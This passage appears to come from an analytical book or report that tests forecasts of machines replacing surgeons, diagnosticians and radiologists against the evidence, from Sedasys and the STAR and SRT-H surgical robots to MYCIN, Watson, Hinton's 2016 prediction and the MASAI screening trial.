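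Outside advisers to the FDA backed Johnson & Johnson's Sedasys machine in May 2009, but the agency refused to approve it in 2010, according to AORN's *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System*. The FDA approved it on 3 May 2013 for healthy patients having routine colonoscopies or examinations of the upper gut, according to Johnson & Johnson's *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System* (2013). Citeline's *Ethicon Gains PMA For SEDASYS; Opens New Opportunity In GI Medicine* put the potential American market at 15 million procedures.

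Johnson & Johnson withdrew the Sedasys machine in March 2016. The company said it wanted to invest elsewhere, and denied that safety was the reason. AORN's *The Sinking of Sedasys* gives more reasons. The FDA had required an anaesthetist to be on call, but did not make clear whether that meant in the room or in the building. Many patients were too ill to qualify, and some hospitals feared lawsuits.

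Payment was probably the largest obstacle. Sedasys cost $150 to $200 per patient, against $600 to $2,000 for an anaesthetist. But insurers usually paid the clinic one fixed sum for the procedure and its supplies, and paid the anaesthetist separately. Using the machine therefore saved the insurer the anaesthetist's fee, while the clinic had to pay for the machine's supplies out of its fixed sum and might also have to spend as much as $200,000 on the equipment.

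The American Society of Anesthesiologists had also campaigned against Sedasys but backed down once the FDA limited the machine to routine procedures, according to Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016). In May 2015 the company issued a recall after finding that disinfectants not covered by its instructions had damaged the control unit's plastic, according to ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*.

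Sedasys could lightly sedate healthy patients. Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle used it in more than 8,000 procedures and reported greater efficiency and happier patients. But light sedation of healthy people is a small part of an anaesthetist's work, so the claim that Sedasys covered the job was weak, and the claim that hospitals would adopt it widely failed. In February 2015, *5 white-collar jobs robots already have taken* (Sherman, 2015) listed anaesthetists and surgeons among those whose work was going to machines, with Sedasys as the main example. Only four hospitals had taken part in Sedasys's initial launch.

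## Robots that operate on soft tissue by themselves

A bone-milling robot follows a plan approved beforehand, but a robot operating on soft organs by itself has to revise its plan during the operation because the organs move and change shape. The two best-documented systems that do this are STAR, which stitches intestines, and SRT-H, which clips and cuts the two tubes that join a gallbladder to the body. Their published results come from pigs and pig organs.

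### Why soft tissue is hard

*Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy*, a review of autonomous surgery, compares the surgical instrument to a driverless car, the surgical technique to the driving and the patient's anatomy to the road. Engineers have mostly worked on the instrument, but the anatomy causes most of the difficulty. It moves with every breath and with the gut's contractions, and it differs between patients. Neighbouring organs can have a similar texture, and fat and blood often cover the structures that a surgeon has to find.

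A robot also has trouble measuring how hard it is pulling. A surgeon judges this by feel, but a robot's long instrument bends and rubs against the opening in the patient's skin, which obscures the force at its tip.

Language models learned to write from billions of pages, but there is no comparable record of how surgeons move their hands. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports that surgeons used hand-held instruments for 76 per cent of minimally invasive abdominal operations in an American sample from 2012 to 2019. The only record of such an operation is video. Programs can estimate the instruments' movements from video, but when something blocks the view even the best are wrong by 5 millimetres or more. In the paper's simulations, a depth error of 2.7 millimetres ruined most attempts to lift an appendix.

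Mistakes are also hard to undo. A surgeon who cuts the wrong duct can only try to repair it.

### STAR's stitches

STAR, short for Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, sews the two ends of a cut intestine back together. American surgeons do this more than a million times a year, and the bowel can leak if the stitches are loose or uneven. *Supervised autonomous robotic soft tissue surgery* (Shademan, Decker and colleagues, 2016) described a first version that worked on pig intestine held still outside the body. A person put fluorescent tags on the tissue, one camera tracked the tags, another mapped the surface in three dimensions, and a program calculated where each stitch should go. The team had written surgeons' technique into the program as rules, which made this piece of surgery a routine task in the terms of Autor, Levy and Murnane.

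Shademan and colleagues reported that STAR's stitches were more even than those of expert surgeons and withstood more pressure before leaking. All four living pigs survived. But the fastest of these operations took 35 minutes, against 8 for a surgeon working by hand, according to Children's National's *Supervised Autonomous In Vivo Robotic Surgery on Soft Tissues is Feasible*. Strickland's *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First* reported that the researchers helped the robot in about 40 per cent of trials. Blake Hannaford, a surgical robotics researcher at the University of Washington, told Strickland that people had placed the tags and that surgeons often do this job with staplers, which take seconds.

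The surgeon Peter Kim, a member of the team, forecast in May 2016 that with the right partner some or all of the technology could reach the bedside within two years. In January 2022 the team was still reporting operations on pigs. The forecast was wrong about the date, though the team may not have found the right partner.

By then STAR could work through small openings, on bowel that moved as the animal breathed. Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, describe the procedure:

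1. People hang the two ends of the bowel in position with threads and mark their corners with fluorescent tags.
2. A neural network follows the tags and detects the pause between breaths.
3. STAR maps the tissue and proposes two plans, one with evenly spaced stitches and one with extra stitches at the corners. It discards any plan in which the tool would hit the tissue.
4. The operator chooses a plan.
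5. STAR places a stitch, waits while an assistant clears the loose thread, and pulls the stitch tight.
6. STAR maps the tissue again. If it has moved more than 3 millimetres, STAR asks the operator to start a new plan.
7. If a stitch misses, the operator shifts the tool slightly and repeats it.

Choosing between the robot's plans corresponds to level 3 on the scale of autonomy. Saeidi and colleagues compared STAR with four surgeons on artificial bowel that moved as if the patient were breathing:

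| | STAR | Surgeons, hand-held instruments | Surgeons, da Vinci robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle corrections per stitch | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.44 |
| Average gap between stitches | 3.05 mm | 2.28 mm | 1.58 mm |
| Variation in the gap, as a share of the average | 26% | 45% | 41% |
| Average time | 55 minutes | 51 minutes | 32 minutes |

STAR placed 83 per cent of its stitches correctly at the first attempt, compared with 58 per cent for the 2016 version. The claim that it was more consistent than surgeons depends partly on how consistency is measured. Surgeons using the da Vinci system placed their stitches about half as far apart as STAR did, and their spacing varied less (a standard deviation of 0.65 mm against 0.80 mm). STAR's spacing was more consistent only when the standard deviation was divided by the average gap. Saeidi and colleagues divided because small gaps naturally vary less, but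 whether a patient's bowel leaks depends on the actual size of the gaps.

In four living pigs, the share of stitches right first time fell to 66 per cent, even though a person now approved every firing of the needle. The operations took 62 minutes on average. One surgeon operating by hand on one pig took 26 minutes and got 57 per cent of stitches right first time. A week later the researchers removed the repaired bowel and pumped it up to a limit of 1.2 pounds per square inch. The surgeon's repair and two of STAR's held at the limit, but STAR's other two gave way at 0.12 and 0.23. Saeidi and colleagues say these results match their earlier ones. One comparison pig is too few to tell whether a surgeon would have done better, but the results don't support a general claim that the robot outperformed experts in living animals.

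### SRT-H's gallbladders

In July 2025 Axel Krieger, a Johns Hopkins engineer who had worked on both versions of STAR, and a new team published *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that learned from examples instead of following written rules. The system controlled a da Vinci robot during one stage of removing a gallbladder. Two tubes hold the organ in place, a duct that carries bile and an artery. The surgeon closes each tube with three clips and cuts between the clips. The researchers split this stage into 17 steps. The robot first grasps the neck of the gallbladder. It then takes eight steps on each tube, placing three clips and making one cut, and returning to its starting position after each of these four actions.

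The examples came from two research assistants, who sat at the robot's console and repeatedly performed the steps on 34 gallbladders from dead pigs, producing more than 18,000 demonstrations and about 20 hours of recordings (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, *ImitateCholec*, 2026). They could repeat a step on the same organ because they used clips that didn't lock and stopped the scissors just short of cutting. They deliberately started some demonstrations from bad positions to show how to recover from an error. Krieger told Medical Design Briefs that the system had watched videos of expert surgeons, but the assistants were not clinicians and had been trained by a surgical resident.

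SRT-H has two neural networks, one that chooses the next step in words and one that turns the words into movement. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* describes the cycle:

1. Every three seconds the planner takes the five latest images from the camera and names the next step, such as placing the second clip on the left tube.
2. It also predicts whether the robot has gone wrong and, if so, picks one of 18 corrections, such as moving the right arm to the right.
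3. If it has predicted an error, the correction goes to the movement network. Otherwise the name of the step does.
4. The movement network combines this instruction with images from the camera and from two small cameras on the instruments, and generates about two seconds of motion.

In testing, the planner named the right step 97 per cent of the time and was right 95 per cent of the time about whether a correction was needed, but it chose the right correction only 70 per cent of the time. A wrong choice is often harmless, because the planner chooses again three seconds later. The planner's instructions are in ordinary language, so a surgeon can read what the robot is about to do and overrule it by speaking.

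SRT-H completed all 17 steps on each of the eight gallbladders in the test, none of which it had trained on. It corrected itself about six times per gallbladder, according to ZME Science. People still loaded the clips and changed the tools, as a nurse would for a surgeon. In a small comparison with an expert surgeon, the robot moved its instruments less and more smoothly, but took about 41 per cent longer.

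The test left out much of what makes the operation difficult. The organs did not move with breathing or bleed, though the system still worked when the researchers added red dye to imitate blood. A third arm held the gallbladder still and upright. Before the recordings began, a person had cleared away the tissue around the two tubes so that both were plainly visible. The researchers also excluded organs with unusual anatomy, about one in ten, such as those where the artery crossed the duct.

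### What eight successes can show

If a robot fails at each operation with probability p, its chance of succeeding n times in a row is

(1 − p)^n

At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, eight successes on eight gallbladders rule out only failure rates above about 31 per cent. At that rate, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.69^8, or about 5 per cent. The robot may well be far more reliable than that, but eight cases are too few to show it. Counting steps gives the same result. The robot completed 136 steps without failing, which limits the failure rate to about 2.2 per cent per step, or again about 31 per cent over the 17 steps for each gallbladder.

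The same formula gives the number of successes needed to rule out lower rates. It is roughly 3 divided by the rate.

| Failure rate to rule out | Operations needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 31% | 8 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.3% | 998 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The row for 0.3 per cent matters most, because it is close to the rate at which surgeons do serious harm in this operation. The error they fear most is injuring the main bile duct, usually after mistaking it for the gallbladder's own duct. Estimates for keyhole surgery mostly range from 2 to 5 injuries per 1,000 operations. Americans have more than 750,000 gallbladders removed a year, so a rate of 3 per 1,000 means about 2,250 injuries a year.

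Even 998 operations without an injury would show only that the robot's injury rate is probably no higher than 0.3 per cent. With one injury, it would take about 1,580 operations to show the same. A randomised trial would need about 15,600 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting that a robot had halved that rate to 0.15 per cent.

The comparison is also biased in the robot's favor. A surgeon's 3 injuries per 1,000 come from whole operations on patients with all kinds of anatomy, many of them inflamed. Most of these injuries happen because the surgeon misreads the anatomy, but in the SRT-H test a person had already exposed the tubes. The formula assumes that future cases will resemble the test cases, so even a thousand successes on such gallbladders would be weak evidence about the patients most at risk.

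On the website for *SRT-H* (2025), Kim and colleagues also write that longer procedures carry a higher risk of failure. To keep the failure rate for the whole 17-step procedure below 0.3 per cent, the robot could fail at no more than about one step in 5,700. They aim to build robots that recover from small errors, since no robot will avoid them all. Krieger ranked reliability first among the remaining problems and said that a robot has to work consistently "across thousands of cases".

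### Live animals in 2026

Krieger said in November 2025 that the next stage was live animals. In September 2026 another group, Yee and colleagues in Seoul, reported an experiment on live rabbits. They fixed small sensors to a surgeon's ordinary keyhole instruments and recorded the instruments' angle, depth and grip during appendix removals on four rabbits. A program trained on the 849 recordings, 135 minutes in all, then controlled two robot arms in four other live rabbits. It had to grasp and lift the appendix, bring up a second instrument, close its jaws on the tissue and cut with an electric current.

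The program finished in three of the four rabbits, taking 15 to 34 seconds in each. The surgeon positioned the instruments, pressed a key to begin each phase and could take over at any moment. The keypresses were needed because software meant to recognise the phase agreed with the surgeon only 25 per cent of the time. In the fourth rabbit, one arm started in an awkward position and a safety limit stopped it before the program could act, so the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the following week. One failure in four is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 75 per cent.

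Two of the group's other findings suggest that progress here will be harder to speed up than progress in writing. Once the program had half of the live recordings, earlier training on rabbit cadavers made almost no difference to its accuracy, which is discouraging for SRT-H, whose demonstrations all come from organs outside the body. The group also found that accuracy on recordings was a poor guide to safety. When they allowed the program to adjust more of its image-processing network, its predictions came closer to the surgeons' recorded movements, but in simulation the share of attempts in which it strained dangerously against the tissue or the entry port rose from 6 to 69 per cent. A company can test a language model overnight on stored text, but to test a surgical robot it needs simulators, carcasses and eventually living animals.

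Some engineers avoid learned movement because a system that learns everything from examples gives no guarantee that its next movement will be safe. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026), for example, describes a robot that cuts out kidney tumours in fixed stages. A neural network builds a labelled three-dimensional map of the tissue, but an ordinary program plans the cuts, and a person can reject a plan before the robot carries it out. But engineers have to specify the stages beforehand, a requirement that made STAR so dependent on careful preparation of the tissue.

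In July 2026, two humanoid robots removed gallbladders from live pigs, according to ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026). Cockerill's *World First* (2026) reported that surgeons controlled the robots throughout, and that one surgeon hoped the technique would allow surgeons to operate remotely. This is teleoperation, as with da Vinci. It shows that a humanoid robot can hold surgical instruments steadily enough to remove a gallbladder, but the operations relied on the surgeons' skill.

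### Elon Musk's forecasts

Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a humanoid robot named Optimus, has made the most widely reported recent forecasts. On 27 April 2025 he wrote that robots would surpass good surgeons "within a few years" and the best ones "within ~5 years", or by about April 2030 (The Indian Sun, 2025). In January 2026 he shortened the five-year forecast to three years, or early 2029. He added that by 2030 Optimus robots that were "great surgeons" would probably outnumber all the surgeons on Earth (Fortune, 2026).

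None of these forecasts is due yet. The easiest to check is the one about numbers. To match the world's surgeons, Tesla would have to build more than a million robots in about four years, and each would have to operate superbly. Tesla's earlier dates for Optimus have slipped. In 2022 Musk suggested that the first production models could be available in 2023, and in 2024 he gave 2026 as the date for selling them, according to The Independent.

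The forecasts about skill are harder to score because Musk did not say what a robot has to be better at. His example in 2025 was a robot, built by his company Neuralink, that inserts threads slightly wider than a red blood cell into the brain. Surgeons could not do that by hand, but they also could not reshape a cornea by hand as finely as lasers have done for decades. If being better at one task is enough, machines met that standard long before he made the forecast. If he meant the whole occupation, a robot would also have to find its way through inflamed tissue, stop unexpected bleeding and decide when to abandon the plan. No published system has done these things unaided in a living animal.

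Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, told The Independent that Musk's three-year claim was "not credible" and that robots would not be widely performing major surgery for many years. A doctor in surgical training wrote in Future Medicine's *Three Years to Redundancy?* (2026) that they first laughed at the claim, but thought Musk knew enough about technology to deserve a proper answer. Krieger, who would gain more than most from a rapid takeover, expects robots to take on tasks such as suturing and clipping under a surgeon's supervision, much as cars got cruise control before anyone tried to build them without steering wheels.

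Surgeons have an interest in doubting such forecasts, and people who doubted that machines would write well were wrong within a decade. Robots have also improved quickly by the standards of surgery. In nine years they went from needing help with two in five stitches to performing a whole stage of an operation. The shortage of recordings could ease, because da Vinci robots track every movement of their instruments in some three million operations a year, and sensors like those in Seoul could track hand-held instruments too.

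Musk's forecast that robots will surpass the best surgeons by early 2029 is very probably too early, at least for whole operations on soft organs. That date is little more than two years away, and the evidence so far comes from eight organs outside the body and a few living animals. The forecast could come true before a trial of thousands of patients proved it, but hospitals could hardly use such a robot without that proof. ROBODOC, which worked on rigid bone, took 16 years to get from its first patient to American clearance for hip replacement.

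Musk also said that applying to medical school was now "pointless", according to Future Medicine. An American who started medical school in 2026 would qualify as a general surgeon in about 2035, after four years there and at least five more of training. If Musk is right, robots will by then have been better than the best surgeons for six years. If the researchers surveyed in 2016 were right about 2053, the student would work for 18 years before machines had an even chance of doing the job better.

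## Computer diagnosis and the forecast about radiologists

Many doctors and engineers expected computers to take over much of diagnosis by the end of the twentieth century, because diagnosis means drawing a conclusion from information and, unlike surgery, doesn't involve handling tissue that moves and bleeds. Textbooks had listed the signs of diseases for centuries, and a computer could store far more of them than a doctor could remember.

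By 1959 a group of doctors in New York was working with IBM on a program to diagnose blood diseases. *Digital Futures Past* (Greene and Lea, 2019) describes how this project and others fared. Keeve Brodman, a psychiatrist who led a separate project at Cornell, wrote that year that a machine could interpret symptoms because the process could be "in all aspects logical". Ten years later the group working with IBM conceded that the most it could promise was a program that agreed with the textbooks, even though blood diseases are easier than most to set out as a logical tree. Researchers also had trouble scoring their programs, because when experts disagreed about a diagnosis, nobody could say whether the computer was right.

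Programs that interpret electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, did succeed. They appeared in the 1960s and became so ordinary that people stopped thinking of them as computer diagnosis.

### Schwartz's and Maxmen's forecasts

The best-known early forecast is *Medicine and the Computer* (Schwartz, 1970), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* by William Schwartz, a professor of medicine at Tufts University in Boston. He expected computers to have their greatest effect by "augmenting and, in some cases, largely replacing" the intellectual work of doctors, and gave 2000 as the date. According to *AI for the M.D.* (Szolovits, 2019), he hoped that medical schools would then teach more about the social and psychological sides of illness and attract students interested in the behavioural and information sciences. Schwartz also warned of legal, economic and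 organisational problems, which turned out to matter a great deal.

Jerrold Maxmen, also a physician, went further in *The post-physician era* (1976). He expected computers to make the diagnosis, choose the treatment and estimate the patient's chances. "Medics" with less training than doctors would work alongside the computers, and a small number of highly trained generalists would oversee the system. *A 20–20 Vision* (McConnell, 1983), a lecture to hospital pharmacists, describes the timetable, in which private practice would disappear in the first decade of the twenty-first century and doctors would be extinct by about 2025.

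Maxmen thought the change would come about as patients got used to seeing nurse practitioners and other staff who relied on computers. Doctors would speed up their own disappearance because they would not want to do work that a medic and a computer did better. McConnell applied the same reasoning to hospitals and concluded that computers or medics would take over nine of the ten clinical functions of pharmacists. Of the professions then working in hospitals, he thought only the practical nurse at the bedside would still be needed.

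Maxmen's forecast was wrong. The United States has about a million working doctors, more than twice as many as when he wrote. His book was also partly a proposal. He said he hoped to offer "an innovative, viable and desirable alternative" to a health system in crisis, and someone who wants a change may be too ready to believe it will happen.

### How MYCIN's rules worked

Forecasts like Maxmen's seemed reasonable partly because of MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers began developing in 1972 to advise doctors on treating serious infections. *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) describes a version with 200 rules, and by 1978 the program had almost 500. In plain words, Rule 37 is as follows.

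If:

- nobody is certain what the organism is, and
- it is gram-negative (a standard laboratory stain leaves it pink, not purple), and
- it is shaped like a rod, and
- it grows in the presence of oxygen,

then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true). If some of the conditions were themselves uncertain, MYCIN took the least certain one and multiplied it by the rule's own factor. Suppose the laboratory was sure of everything except the shape, which it put at 0.7. The conclusion then got 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. When two rules supported the same conclusion with factors x and y, MYCIN combined them as

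x + y(1 − x)

A second rule with a factor of 0.5 would therefore have raised 0.56 to 0.78.

MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To recommend a drug, it had to identify the likely organism, so it looked up every rule that could help. It then looked for rules that could establish whether those rules' conditions were met, and prompted the doctor for any fact it needed, such as a stain result. The doctor typed the answers at a terminal, as in the *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*. Other rules determined the treatment. One excluded five drugs, including vancomycin, if the patient had meningitis, an infection of the lining of the brain.

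The Stanford group was trying to turn diagnosis into what Autor, Levy and Murnane later called a routine task, by writing down its rules. It succeeded for a narrow part of medicine. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested MYCIN on ten difficult cases of meningitis, chosen by a doctor who did not know how it worked. MYCIN, five specialists from the Stanford faculty and three less senior people each prescribed for every case from the same written summary. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that a computer was involved.

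| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Share | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 65% | 0 |
| Best-rated Stanford specialist | 50 | 62.5% | 1 |
| Treatment the patients received | 46 | 57.5% | 0 |
| Average of the five specialists | 44.4 | 55.5% | 0.4 |
| Senior resident | 36 | 45% | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 | 30% | 3 |

MYCIN did as well as the specialists, but the test does not show that it was better. It led the best of them by two ratings out of 80, on only ten cases. The judges also disagreed with each other, so even the highest score was 65 per cent. In the three cases where a majority of the judges did not accept MYCIN's treatment, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and at least half of the judges wanted two drugs.

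The test also left out much of a doctor's work, because somebody had already examined the patient, noticed the rash and decided what to put in the summary. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that they had not studied whether doctors would accept the program, what it would cost or who would be legally responsible for its advice. No hospital ever used MYCIN routinely.

### Why the early programs disappointed

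In 1987 Schwartz and two computer scientists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Patil and Szolovits, assessed Schwartz's forecast. They reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* that few, if any, diagnostic programs were acting as consultants to doctors, and explained why.

Programs built on rules, like MYCIN, were hard to enlarge because the programmer had to anticipate how each rule would interact with every other. Although the rules looked independent, new ones often interfered with old ones in ways that were hard to repair. The number of pairs of rules grows from 19,900 with 200 rules to 124,750 with 500, so a program covering all of internal medicine would have had far too many to check. The rules also recorded what experts did but not why. Companies had more success using such programs for jobs like finding faults in telephone lines, because a missed fault does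 less harm than a wrong diagnosis.

Other programs, such as INTERNIST, compared the patient's symptoms with a stored profile of each disease. They scored each match by how often a symptom occurs in the disease, how strongly it points to that disease and how serious the symptom is. These programs could be impressive, but they performed badly when a disease looked unusual, changed over time or occurred alongside another one. They also could not allow for the effects of earlier treatment or explain their conclusions to a doctor.

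By the late 1970s researchers were trying to make programs reason about causes. Such a program could, for example, recognize that a patient had lost too little blood to explain a severe anaemia, and look for another cause. Even on the fast computers of the time, the program was so slow that it had to use detailed reasoning only for difficult cases.

Schwartz and his colleagues still thought it possible that a range of programs would "greatly assist the physician" by 2000. But they summarised the 1970 forecast as saying that computers would extend the doctor's intellect, and left out its prediction that they would largely replace some of it. In 2019 Szolovits, one of the three, wrote that Schwartz's dream had mostly remained a dream. The milder forecast, that computers would assist doctors, has come true in the 2020s, about 25 years late.

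IBM repeated the promise in the 2010s. Its Watson computer beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM then offered it to hospitals as an adviser on cancer treatment. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent about $62 million on a version that it never used to treat patients. Eliza Strickland's IEEE Spectrum report on Watson, which Puentedura (2019) reproduces in *The Thinking Sidecar*, is subtitled "How IBM overpromised and underdelivered on AI health care". Unlike a quiz question, the choice of a cancer treatment often has no single correct answer that somebody has already written down.

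### "People should stop training radiologists now"

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*). He compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but has not yet looked down.

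He had good reasons to choose radiology. Neural networks had recently become very good at recognising objects in photographs, and they needed large numbers of digital images to train on. A radiologist explains in CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* that nearly every American X-ray, CT and MRI scan is available digitally. Other researchers agreed with him. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Primary Care*, a study of British doctors' opinions, quotes a forecast that algorithms would take over the work of radiologists and pathologists in "years, not decades".

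The economist Joshua Gans was in the room and found the argument compelling. Two other leading AI researchers, Richard Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, were on stage with Hinton and did not object. Gans later pointed out that Hinton had made a prediction and then given advice. The prediction, that AI would interpret images better than radiologists by 2021 or at the latest 2026, is a capability claim, which was within Hinton's expertise. The advice also depends on the coverage, adoption and employment claims, about which he had no special knowledge.

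In their 2018 book *Prediction Machines*, Gans and his co-authors listed five tasks that people would still do in the short and medium term: choosing which image to take, using live images during procedures, interpreting the machine's output, training machines on new technology and overruling them when necessary. They noted that specialists other than radiologists might do this work.

Advice about training also has to hold for a whole career. A radiologist's residency, the paid training after medical school, often lasts five or six years, so a doctor who began it in 2017 finished in 2022 or 2023 and can expect to work until the 2050s. Even if machines take over the whole job in 2040, that doctor will have had a long and well-paid career. American hospitals offered 1,208 radiology training places in 2025. At that rate, five years without new trainees would have left the country with about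 6,000 fewer radiologists, worsening its existing shortage.

### How well machines read scans

Hinton's claim about capability came true almost at once on some narrow tasks. In 2017 researchers released CheXNet, a neural network trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, which detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But CheXNet did only one task on one kind of image. Deena Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that the FDA had cleared more than 700 radiology models by 2025, most of them equally narrow. About 60 per cent dealt with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which together account for a minority of scans. To get help with an ordinary day's work, a radiologist would need dozens of models and would have to know which one to use for each scan.

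The models also do worse in hospitals than in tests. A model's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital it was not trained on, partly because the equipment differs. Of the models cleared in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38 per cent had been tested at only one. Developers usually train models only on clear images with an undisputed diagnosis. A radiologist told Mousa about a model that labelled surgical staples as bleeding, because staples leave bright streaks on the image.

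Breast screening had already shown that trials of diagnostic software could mislead. In the 1990s companies sold software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms (X-rays of the breast), and radiologists did better with it in trials. The FDA approved it in 1998. From 2001 Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, paid radiologists $7 extra for each screening mammogram they read with it. By 2010 radiologists used it for about 74 per cent of American mammograms.

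A study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics then found that clinics that adopted the software did 20 per cent more biopsies and found no more cancers. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who read films with the software's marks found barely half of the cancers, while a group that read the same films without them found 68 per cent. The gap was largest where the software had missed the cancer, which suggests that readers took an unmarked film to be healthy. The claim that clinics would adopt the software came true before the claim about what it could do, because Medicare paid extra for its use. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

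The newer software has passed a much harder test. In Sweden two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard reading or to a system in which a commercial AI program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

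Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of the clear result.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
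| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44 per cent less reading in the AI group, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. If the ordinary system takes 200 readings for every 100 women, the AI system would take about 112.

The trial found 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, which newspapers reported as a 12 per cent cut. But the true effect could be anything from a 35 per cent reduction to an 18 per cent increase, so the trial did not establish that AI reduced interval cancers. The researchers had set out to show only that the AI system was not more than 20 per cent worse, and they did.

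The rise in sensitivity may partly reflect the detection of cancers that would never have caused illness. The sensitivity figures and the interval cancers imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other. The AI group therefore had about 76 more cancers found at screening, but only 11 fewer found in the following two years. Some of the other 65 or so would probably have caused illness later, and finding those early is the purpose of screening, but the trial was too short to show how many there were.

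Within those limits, MASAI is the best evidence so far that AI can do part of a radiologist's work without harming patients. It was the only randomised trial of AI in breast screening to have reported results, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, and many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the method. But a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. The program mostly replaced the second reader, and mammograms in the United States usually have only one reader.

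AI can also find things in scans that radiologists do not look for or cannot see. *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (Topol, 2026) gives the examples of heart disease risk in mammograms and pancreatic cancer in chest scans taken for other reasons. These abilities go beyond what Hinton forecast, but they do not replace work that radiologists were already doing.

Hinton's claim about capability was therefore partly correct. By 2021, the end of his five years, machines had matched or beaten radiologists at many single questions, but not across the whole range of scans. Products on sale in 2025 still covered only a small fraction of that range. Unless that has changed very quickly, his ten-year limit has also passed without the forecast coming true.

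### The rest of the job, and the number of radiologists

Researchers who followed radiologists in three hospitals in 2012 found that the radiologists spent only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. The rest went on supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching, and checking which scan a patient needed. If machines did all of the interpreting and nothing else changed, 64 radiologists could do the work of 100, so the profession would lose many jobs but would not disappear.

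A reader commenting on Mousa's article pointed out a weakness in the figure. The study covered hospital staff, but many radiologists now work from home, reading scans all day and rarely speaking to a patient. If such a radiologist spends 90 per cent of the time on images, the same calculation leaves 10 jobs out of 100. Jeff Chang, who used to read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift, now runs a company whose software drafts the conclusions of radiology reports. He told *Fortune* that it saves close to an hour per shift, which is useful but much less than either calculation implies.

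The employment claim has been wrong so far. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of radiologists working in the United States has grown by about 10 per cent in ten years. Stempniak reports in *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* that the Mayo Clinic, which uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology and cardiology, has increased its radiology staff by 55 per cent since 2016, to 400. In May 2026 a recruitment site counted 7,469 open radiology jobs, 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days.

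Pay has also risen. Mousa gives an average of $520,000 in 2025, 48 per cent more than in 2015. American prices rose by about a third over the decade, so the real gain was closer to 10 per cent. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a survey by the medical website Medscape that gives $571,000 for 2025 and found a 9 per cent rise in one year. Radiologists' caseloads grew by 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025, and this growth explains much of the shortage.

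Gans compares radiologists to the canary that miners used to detect gas. A dead canary may have died of something else, but a live one shows that the air is safe. Since experts thought radiology was the job most at risk, he takes its health as good news for other jobs. The comparison works only if radiologists have been exposed to the kind of AI that might replace them. A 2024 estimate was that 48 per cent of radiologists used AI at all, and nearly all of those used it as an assistant. Radiologists have done well alongside AI that helps them, but that doesn't show what would happen if hospitals let it work alone.

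### Hinton's reply

In May 2025 Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He now expected AI and radiologists together to interpret most medical images, which would make radiologists more accurate and much more efficient.

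This is a different forecast, because in 2016 he had said that AI would do the work better than radiologists, and in 2025 he said that radiologists would do it with AI. Limiting the original claim to image analysis makes the capability forecast more reasonable, but it removes the case for his advice to stop training radiologists, since machines would do only about a third of the job. Kristian Hammond had defended his Pulitzer forecast with the same argument about timing.

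### Licensing, payment and liability

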